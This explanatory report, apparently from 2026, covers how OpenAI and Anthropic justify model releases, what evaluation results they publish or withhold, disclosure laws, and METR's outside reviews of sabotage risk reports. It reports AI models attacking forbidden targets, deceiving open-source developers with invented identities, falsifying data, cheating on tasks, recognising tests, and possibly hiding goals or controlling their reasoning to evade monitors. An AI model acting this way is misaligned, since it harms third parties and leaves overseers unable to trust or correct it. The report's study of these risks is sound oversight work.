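OpenAI had to protect against people misusing Astra and against Astra causing harm by itself. The first defence against misuse is for the model to refuse dangerous requests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59 per cent. Classifiers then screen for dangerous content that the model failed to refuse.

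Four private red-teaming organisations tried to get past the combined safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI itself found new ways to get help with developing exploits and added protections against them. The outside testers' results are encouraging, but OpenAI's findings suggest that someone with enough time and information can still get past the safeguards.

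With the normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit. It completed 92 per cent for vetted defenders with Daybreak Blue access. Much of the protection therefore depends on OpenAI choosing those users well and noticing if someone takes over one of their accounts.

OpenAI restricted access to the model as a whole only briefly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme got Astra first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI limited access to Astra's hacking abilities more strictly. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features.

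OpenAI relied mainly on alignment evaluations to show that Astra would not cause harm on its own. In one evaluation, models worked on extremely hard hacking tasks with an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In another, models doing office work encountered a warning or a locked resource. Sol tried to get around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent.

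OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 past tasks from its own programmers. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference too large to be chance. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, where Astra reveals less than Sol. If the monitor was only 47 per cent as likely to catch severe misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, the two models could have been equally prone to it. The test with the forbidden target doesn't have this weakness, because testers can see whether the model attacked.

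A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, calls broad claims about alignment "bullshit" when they are based on counts from mundane tasks, whether Anthropic or OpenAI makes them. That seems too harsh for claims about how often a model will overstep in everyday programming. The objection is fair when a lab claims that a model wouldn't do something catastrophic in a rare situation, because tens of thousands of ordinary tasks may not include such a situation.

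If Astra misbehaves in use, a second monitor reads its reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. It runs alongside the model, so harm can happen before the monitor reacts, and it can't automatically pause some requests that reach Astra through other companies' software.

Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI asked both models to follow rules about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When their reasoning was of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. A model that can control its reasoning in this way could more easily keep incriminating content out of it.

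OpenAI acknowledged this decline in its *Safety overview* (2026) on the day of release, but was still confident in deploying Astra because the model was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. In effect, the company accepted weaker monitoring in return for better behaviour. This is reasonable if the behaviour is as good as the tests suggest, but weaker monitoring also makes it harder to check whether it is. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond "a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

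### What outside testers found, and who decided

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects that were not part of the challenge. It wrote malicious code, invented identities to deceive the projects' developers and made legitimate contributions to win their trust. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

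On 28 September the institute reported that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, had completed attacks on simulated projects considerably more often than Sol. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute could not tell whether it would also attack real projects. In OpenAI's test with the forbidden target, the two models had ranked the other way round. Astra may be more careful than Sol in some settings and less careful in others. It is also a better hacker, so it may complete more of the attacks it starts.

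Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of the samples that it might be in a test. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

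Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's warnings that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that Astra is reliable elsewhere. The change made the card more accurate, but anyone who read only the first version got a more confident account.

After SAG made a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The company hasn't named any individual decision-maker, published the recommendation, or disclosed whether any member of SAG disagreed. The card doesn't mention a review by the board's safety committee. SAG and the leadership both relied on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI has published only a summary of it because some details could help attackers.

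### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This description gives the kind of failure but not how often it happened or how the model compared with GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra doesn't always stay within its scope either. On deliberately difficult office tasks, OpenAI recorded an unintended harmful outcome in 3 per cent of runs with the normal instructions about when to ask for approval, compared with 8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI presumably judged that GPT-6.1 Astra fell below some acceptable level, but it hasn't published one. The new model may have behaved worse than its predecessor, or OpenAI may have raised its standard.

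OpenAI had apparently still not released the model by 10 November, when its *Safety* news page showed GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra but not GPT-6.1 Astra. This is weak evidence, since the page shows only the newest posts.

Shelving a model because of its behaviour is a stronger sign that alignment evaluations matter than any promise in a framework. But outsiders find it hard to learn from these decisions, because companies publish system cards when they release models. Outsiders therefore see hundreds of results for models that passed and few for models that failed. A rejected model's scores would show much more clearly which results the company considers too poor for release.

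### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In the system card, it concluded that the model had reached CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2. It rated the risk from misalignment as "low". It had reached the same conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier.

Doubt counts towards a finding of danger at the first biological threshold, CB-1, but against one at the second, CB-2. The CB-2 finding therefore depends much more on how hard the testers looked for expert-level ability.

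The "low" rating for misalignment matches the one Anthropic adopted in August after the cyber incidents. Better alignment scores for a new model would not by themselves restore the confidence Anthropic lost then, because the doubts were also about the tests and monitors it would use to confirm the improvement.

An outsider could check a judgement about Opus 5.5 and AI research only with the kind of staff experience and private progress measures that Anthropic relied on for Mythos 5.1.

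### How the companies treated doubt

Both companies were willing to treat a model as dangerous in biology when they already had the matching safeguards in place. OpenAI treated Astra as High despite mixed results, and Anthropic has done much the same at CB-1. Neither precaution would have stopped a release. Both companies wanted clearer evidence before concluding that a model had reached the higher biological thresholds, which would have required stronger protections.

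OpenAI was more cautious about Astra's hacking ability. In August, it couldn't rule out that the model had Critical ability, so it held back parts of the model's development for weeks. When it declared in September that Astra had reached the threshold, it announced in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release, so the finding delayed Astra less than the earlier doubt had. With GPT-6.1 Astra, doubt about the model's behaviour was apparently enough for OpenAI to stop the release altogether.

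A reader could come closest to reproducing OpenAI's biology findings on Astra, because the company gives both the scores and the thresholds, but would still have to accept those thresholds and guess how many tests must exceed them. The cyber finding is harder to check because OpenAI withholds the names of the products Astra broke into while their makers may still be fixing the flaws. OpenAI published no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra. A reader could go through all of Anthropic's evidence on Opus 5.5 and still disagree with its findings, because the company has no precise definition of "low" and has to judge for itself when a model can replace an expert.

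## What the labs publish and what they withhold

Outsiders who want to check a lab's release decision depend on the documents the lab publishes. These usually contain many test scores but few of the records that show how the scores led to the decision.

### What reaches the public

The table lists the main documents at OpenAI and Anthropic, including two that OpenAI prepares because of the European Union's rules on AI.

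| Document | What the public gets | Who sees more |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's account of its tests, safeguards and conclusions | Staff who ran the tests |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | A redacted version | Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (its goals for improving safeguards) | A redacted version | All full-time employees, the board and the trust |
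| OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Selected results and a summary in the system card | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the leadership |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework for the EU | A summary | The EU's AI Office |
| OpenAI's Model Report for the EU | Related details in the system card | The AI Office |

A system card can change after release. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the card for GPT-6 Astra saying it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after publishing it. The card had described "a 1M token limit" on the text a model could process, but the budget was unlimited. A model with no limit can keep trying longer, so a reader who had compared its result with one from a capped test would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

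Some models never get a system card because the public can't use them. If staff are using such a model, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of it within 30 days of concluding that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those the company has already analysed.

### What usually stays inside

Developers seldom publish item-level results, which record the questions a model got right and wrong. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 60. If the first model got the same 60 right plus ten more, two equally good models would produce a gap at least that one-sided about once in 500 times. If it instead got 30 questions right that the second missed, and missed 20 that the second got right, equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The published scores are the same in both cases, so a reader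 can't tell how strong the evidence is that the first model is better.

Developers also rarely specify which scores would have changed a finding. OpenAI apparently records something similar. For each model covered by its legal framework, it documents why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". Outside critics would find this one of the most useful passages, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish it.

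Internal reports, reviewers' comments and any votes also usually stay private, as they did for Astra.

### One virology test and several kinds of score

Even the scores that labs publish are hard to compare. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment or what to do next. In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported scores on some version of it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how each company ran the test.

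SecureBio recommends a format in which the model must identify every correct answer to a question, and Anthropic used this format for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a single correct answer, which is much easier, and used an early version of the test with a slightly different set of questions. On a question with five options, a model that guesses is right 20 per cent of the time if only one option is correct, but only about 3 per cent of the time if any combination could be correct.

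In the easier format, OpenAI's o3 appeared to be no better at virology than its older model o1, because both scored 59 per cent. When SecureBio tested them in the harder format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. Comparing o3's published 59 per cent with a Claude score from the harder format would also overstate o3's relative performance by 15 points.

Google DeepMind reported no human scores to compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so Reed and colleagues added them from other sources. They acknowledge that the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one. Gemini's lead over the experts is therefore partly due to the difference in format.

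The labs' 2026 scores on virology problems look more alike but are still hard to rank. Anthropic reported 58 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI reported 55.8 per cent for Astra, or 63.1 per cent if every refusal counts as a correct answer. Even if both companies used the same questions and format, that adjustment would move Astra from below Mythos 5.1 to above it. One organisation would have to test both models with the same questions, tools, number of attempts and treatment of refusals to establish which is better.

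### Whether the labs pool their results

No public dataset appears to combine the labs' internal results. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks published scores, uses the virology test partly because Anthropic had described it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Members of the Forum therefore share at least one test, but this doesn't show that they exchange scores or transcripts.

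Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share many details of their evaluations privately with government AI safety institutes. The EU's AI Office may hold the closest thing to a shared collection of evaluation results, because it receives confidential reports from several companies. But those companies still choose many of their own tests, so combining the reports would not make the scores comparable.

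Researchers could use a shared dataset to answer questions that no single lab can, such as how often automated tests and expert trials disagree. To build one without revealing their models' full scores, labs could run an agreed set of questions under identical settings and give a neutral body each model's answer to each question.

### The 2025 critique

The AI safety researcher Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, argued that developers published strong test results and then declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create biological threats. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. Stein-Perlman thought these scores suggested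 that o3 could already give novices that help, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought otherwise.

He made similar complaints about the other two labs. Google DeepMind gave Gemini's results on six multiple-choice tests but did not specify what score would have worried it. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, and Sonnet 4 could be less capable and still be dangerous.

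His other main complaint was poor elicitation. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for the next. METR had previously got 0.51 from the older version, so the choice of method mattered far more than the difference between the models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. When Google DeepMind recalculated one of its scores to allow several attempts, it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Meta had used its own tests to rule out dangerous cyber abilities, but when other researchers repeated those tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent.

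Stein-Perlman admits that he picked his examples of elicitation for being bad, because the public record was too thin for a systematic study. The examples show that large errors happened, but not how common they were. A commenter on the post thought that a demanding threshold might be justified, because the tests left out much of what real work requires, such as keeping track of a long task, but agreed that Anthropic should have explained its reasoning better.

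OpenAI's card for Astra addresses some of these objections. It gives the score and the indicative threshold for each of the four biological design tests behind the finding that Astra is below Critical, so readers can see how close the model came, which they couldn't with o3. OpenAI also reported that it probably couldn't tell if Astra was deliberately underperforming and hiding it, although this weakens OpenAI's conclusions.

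For AI research, the card's text still doesn't give the threshold that Astra's bug-fixing score fell below. Stein-Perlman objected to almost the same omission in 2025, when one of OpenAI's systems solved 70 per cent of a set of professional hacking challenges and OpenAI didn't specify what score would be too high.

The objection does not apply in the same form to cybersecurity, because OpenAI concluded that Astra was dangerous and so had to show that its safeguards were good enough. noze's blog post *GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without the safeguards that ordinary users face. Readers have to judge the safety of the public version from OpenAI's safeguard tests, and OpenAI has not said what results would be good enough.

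Some of OpenAI's conclusions are also only comparisons between models. In its safety overview, OpenAI calls Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. This could be true even if both models were too dangerous to release, so it supports the release only if Sol was acceptably safe and Astra's greater abilities don't cancel out the improvement.

Anthropic still makes comparisons of the kind Stein-Perlman criticised, though with better justification. In May 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond its most capable model. In July it compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The Frontier Model Forum considers such a comparison sound if the earlier model was safe without safeguards, or if the new model will have safeguards similar to those that made the earlier one safe. The comparison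 for Sonnet 4 failed this test in 2025 because the earlier model needed stronger safeguards than Sonnet 4 received. The comparison for Opus 5 can be sound, provided that the assessment of Fable 5 was right.

An explanation can also mislead readers about what has changed. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that Anthropic described its new wording for the higher biological threshold as a clarification in the card but as a revision in the policy itself. thezvi considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach. A reader who relied on the card might not have realised that Anthropic was judging the model by a different standard.

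OpenAI paused work on Astra and reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, which is good evidence that evaluation results sometimes affect labs' decisions. Before this, Stein-Perlman had doubted that they would have much effect in practice.

### A standard for reporting tests

Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford have tried to set out what a useful report should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They cover biological and chemical benchmarks and fall into six groups:

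- the danger that the test is relevant to, with an example question
- how the developer built and graded the test
- the version of the model tested and the elicitation used
- the scores, with their uncertainty and the number of runs
- a comparison with people or another reference point
- how the developer interpreted the results

Under the last heading, a developer should state which results would have contradicted its conclusion and whether it decided this in advance. It should also report any notable disagreements among its staff and how long they had to interpret the results before deployment. These items cover much of what system cards leave out.

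STREAM measures how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. A developer could get full marks for a detailed account of a badly designed test, although the detail would let readers see that the test was bad.

Reed and two colleagues, who all helped write the standard, applied it to the 2025 cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently and then discussed the result with the third. They also let the companies comment. Of the 23 criteria in their tally, 16 were at least partly met by one or more cards, and eight were fully met. No single test met as many. The best-reported test for o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, the best for Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini met five of 19. None of the cards gave an example question, fully described elicitation, or stated what concrete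 results would have overturned its conclusion.

Much of this would be easy to fix, because each company could copy what another already does. But these scores come from three reports in one season and may not hold for the 2026 cards. OpenAI's biology section for Astra gives thresholds, so it would probably do better than the o3 card did on the criterion about contrary results.

### How transparent the labs are overall

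AI companies have become less transparent, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the largest academic study of the subject. The index scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of the finished model. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

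The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed many of the indicators and, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added companies, but that can't explain the whole fall, since OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five. Some of those losses may be due to the harder indicators. Scores also depend on how much effort companies make. Those that prepared their own reports for the researchers scored considerably higher, and Anthropic was one of six for which the researchers had to collect the information themselves.

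Wan and colleagues found that companies published many safety test results but too little about their methods for others to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A high overall score doesn't necessarily help someone check a release decision, because a company can earn many of the points by describing its data, energy use and customers.

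The more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In July, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, which covers their tests and outside checks, with OpenAI slightly ahead.

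The grade for information sharing is a poor guide to how well a lab reports its evaluations. It combines ten indicators, including whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its models, what it has said about regulation and which voluntary commitments it has signed. Others are whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The experts also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders can therefore see the average but not how far the experts disagreed, which is similar to the problem they face with the labs, on a smaller scale.

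### Reasons for secrecy

The best reason to withhold a result is that it could help an attacker, for example by showing which step of making a weapon a model helps with most, or which prompts got past a filter. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the report, giving them to an independent body such as a government institute, and including that body's statement in the report. A developer can also publish a test question with the name of the pathogen removed, as OpenAI did in 2024.

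Some details are dangerous only for a while, such as the names of the products Astra broke into. Once users have installed fixes for the flaws, the names would be much less useful to attackers but would still help outsiders judge how hard the targets were. OpenAI could commit to publishing them after a fixed period.

Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Competitors might learn from a detailed account of elicitation how a company gets the most out of its models. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers show the full method to an outside expert, who can confirm publicly that it followed good practice. Thresholds, sample sizes and the number of reviewers who disagreed have less obvious commercial value.

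Labs sometimes can't avoid legal limits on what they publish. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a public report on a model's nuclear abilities will always be incomplete. Reviewers with security clearance could see the rest. Contracts with testing companies can also restrict publication, but labs help write those contracts and could insist on the right to publish the main results.

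The answers to a published test may end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. OpenAI suspected that this explained Astra's perfect score on a hacking test. This risk is a good reason to keep most questions private, but publishing one example would do little harm. Labs could also publish more of a test when they retire it, after removing anything dangerous, so that outsiders could see what earlier findings were based on.

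These reasons can be sincere and still protect a company from embarrassment. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing the drug. There is no comparable evidence against the AI labs, but a reader who sees only a summary couldn't tell whether a lab left something out for a sincere reason or to protect itself. An outside body with confidential access to the withheld material could help readers judge this, if it were free to report its view.

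### How Anthropic redacts its Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy lists four reasons for removing material from a Risk Report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The list isn't exhaustive, and intellectual property includes "other confidential business information", which could cover a lot. Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum and to disclose each one in the public version. It aims to give a brief reason for each, but warns that many will be very general.

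Marking every redaction lets readers see where the argument has a gap. In an ordinary system card, a developer can omit a test without saying so.

Anthropic considers a report "significantly redacted" if it leaves out so much important information that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. Anthropic may already be close to meeting it, because the company relied on private measures of research progress when judging whether its models could automate research.

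Anthropic must send a significantly redacted report to an outside reviewer only if the report also covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. It has apparently not placed any model above that threshold, so for now heavy redaction does not trigger the requirement. The trust can still ask for an outside review at any time.

### What the law requires

The EU and California already require some disclosure, and New York will do so from 2027.

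| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025, for the duties in the AI Act that the code helps companies meet | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What must the public get? | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | A framework, and a transparency report with each new model | A framework |
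| What goes only to the authorities? | The full framework and Model Reports | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | Incident reports |
| Which authority? | The EU's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The EU's code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer of the most capable models to show that it complies with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the European market. The report must include the evaluation results, the reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The code also asks for at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can therefore see some of the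 individual test inputs and outputs that the public cannot.

METR (2025) has published a sample framework based on the code, so outsiders can at least see what the confidential documents should cover. It includes sections on the qualifications of evaluation teams and the resources they need, two subjects that system cards seldom discuss.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law therefore makes part of Anthropic's voluntary practice compulsory for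 the documents it covers.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework promises action only "as appropriate", a prosecutor will struggle to show that the company broke it. The law may therefore encourage companies to make vaguer promises.

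The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian law, but developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of California's SB 53 and the European code. The document is the complete framework that SB 53 requires, but in the EU it is only a public summary of a longer Safety and Security Framework.

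It covers more kinds of harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, including harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. A single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is enough, while the Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

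OpenAI divides models into three tiers of risk in cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control. The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons closely matches OpenAI's High threshold, and the top tier for cyberattacks closely matches its Critical threshold. OpenAI calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but it publishes only descriptions in words, so a reader can't tell which score would move a model from one tier to the next. For manipulation, OpenAI has no settled tiers and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

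Under the framework, OpenAI will also update a European Model Report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, for example after a serious incident. Every six months, it will decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though many customers may keep using the old one. OpenAI must publish any material change to the framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

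Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires a company to publish its reviewers' votes or the full test results of a model it decided not to release. If OpenAI's staff use GPT-6.1 Astra internally, SB 53 requires the company to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use. The state's public records law exempts those summaries, so outsiders can't request them.

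## Outside review of the labs' judgements

Readers of a published summary can't tell what a lab left out, so they depend on outsiders who see more. Some test the model, others check the lab's reasoning, and others check whether staff followed its procedures. Each kind of review can uncover problems that the other two would miss.

### What each kind of reviewer can find

An outside tester can find abilities or behaviour that the lab's own tests missed. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tests whether models working as coding assistants in an AI lab sabotage safety research. OpenAI has supported pre-release tests by outsiders since GPT-4 and treats their results as a supplement to its own evaluations. It lets outsiders use their own methods, which is valuable because an outsider who reran OpenAI's tests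 would probably repeat its mistakes.

UK AISI warns that its current method might still miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, a misaligned model may have spent months working inside the company. Apollo argues that such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

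A reviewer who checks the lab's reasoning reads the full argument and judges whether the evidence supports it. This reviewer may spot an unjustified step that no test of the model would reveal, but usually has to trust the facts the lab supplies. Reviewers who check whether the lab followed its procedures establish some of those facts, such as whether the right people approved a report.

| Type of review | What it can find | What it may miss |
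|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Abilities and behaviour that the lab overlooked | Gaps in the company's monitoring, and rare or hidden behaviour |
| Checking the reasoning | Conclusions that the evidence doesn't support | False or incomplete information from the company |
| Checking procedure | Skipped tests, missed deadlines and missing approvals | Poor judgement by people who followed the rules |

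### Anthropic's first sabotage risk report

The review of Anthropic's October 2025 pilot sabotage report is the best-documented case of outsiders checking a lab's reasoning. The report listed nine ways that sabotage by Claude Opus 4 could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic mainly argued that the model was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

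Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote an internal review of the report. According to Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team had the same information as the people who wrote it, checked their facts and did its own analysis of many results. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. An internal team can get answers quickly and knows where to look, but its members work for the company they are criticising.

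METR, the non-profit that proposed safety frameworks in 2023, did the outside review. The work began on 20 August and took about ten weeks, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from the alignment tests and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher autonomy threshold. It could also talk to Apollo Research about the early snapshot that Apollo had advised against deploying.

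METR then listed the assumptions its own assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. Several concerned the model's written reasoning. If Anthropic had penalised the model during training for writing down bad intentions, the model might have learned to hide them, and transcripts that showed none would be less reassuring. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

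This was probably the most useful result of the review. METR couldn't inspect the training itself, but it knew which fact the argument depended on, and its question led Anthropic to discover that its own first answer was unreliable.

METR also wanted to check the company's answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency. If one in five of the relevant staff had known of an error, one interview would have had a 20 per cent chance of reaching someone who knew, and ten interviews would have had an 89 per cent chance.

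METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but it had three significant criticisms:

- Opus 4 might act on bad goals without spelling them out in its reasoning, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so.
- The model might recognise alignment tests more often than Anthropic assumed, again without mentioning it.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models.

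An earlier draft of the review contained six significant and 17 minor criticisms. The final version contained three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new. Bowman and colleagues write that the drafting and the two reviews led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of the threats and to change its training so that models' reasoning would be easier to monitor. They did not accept every criticism, and they published without waiting for full agreement.

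### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

METR began reviewing Anthropic's next sabotage report on 11 February 2026, the day after Anthropic published it. The public was already using the model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the review could improve the argument but not affect the decision to release.

METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read the draft of another internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but disagreed with Anthropic on two major points.

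One concern was the strength of the evidence that the model was aligned. Anthropic had relied heavily on invented scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise as artificial. Outside those scenarios, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks and Opus 4.5 in five, though it had not run or checked the two models in the same way. This did not prove that the model had coherent dangerous goals, but it suggested that Anthropic's assessment could miss things.

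METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The company had relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees, and METR thought it was still possible to build tests that would establish such a limit.

Of Anthropic's four key claims, METR was least convinced by the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment, and marked its own view of it as "uncertain". The claim matters because finding no sign of dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them.

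Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's doubts. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that rewarded power-seeking. METR became less worried after learning that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks and that staff had done a basic manual check of those. Anthropic also disclosed that one sabotage test had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at sabotage than the report suggested. This made METR slightly less concerned about the model, but slightly more concerned that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

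Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March. METR assessed it in a second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. The significant ones were that Anthropic paid too little attention to misalignment from sources other than reinforcement learning, and that it should specify more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR did not drop its doubts about recognised tests and hidden goals. It published both reviews on 12 March, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic's changes had resolved.

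METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its internal coding work, up from 10 per cent. If Anthropic picks that 10 per cent at random and a model misbehaves in six separate sessions, there is a better than even chance that none of those sessions is monitored.

David Rein, a METR employee, tested some of these protections by spending three weeks trying to defeat parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, with substantial access to its systems and staff. METR (2026) reports that he found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, but that none severely undermined the main claims of the Opus 4.6 report. His test supports the safeguards more strongly than reading about them could have, though it covers only the parts he attacked.

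It is easy to overstate how much of a system a red-team test covered. On 7 April, Anthropic published its next assessment, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it corrected the text to make clear that red-teamers had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. No outside review of the assessment appears to be public.

### The latest review

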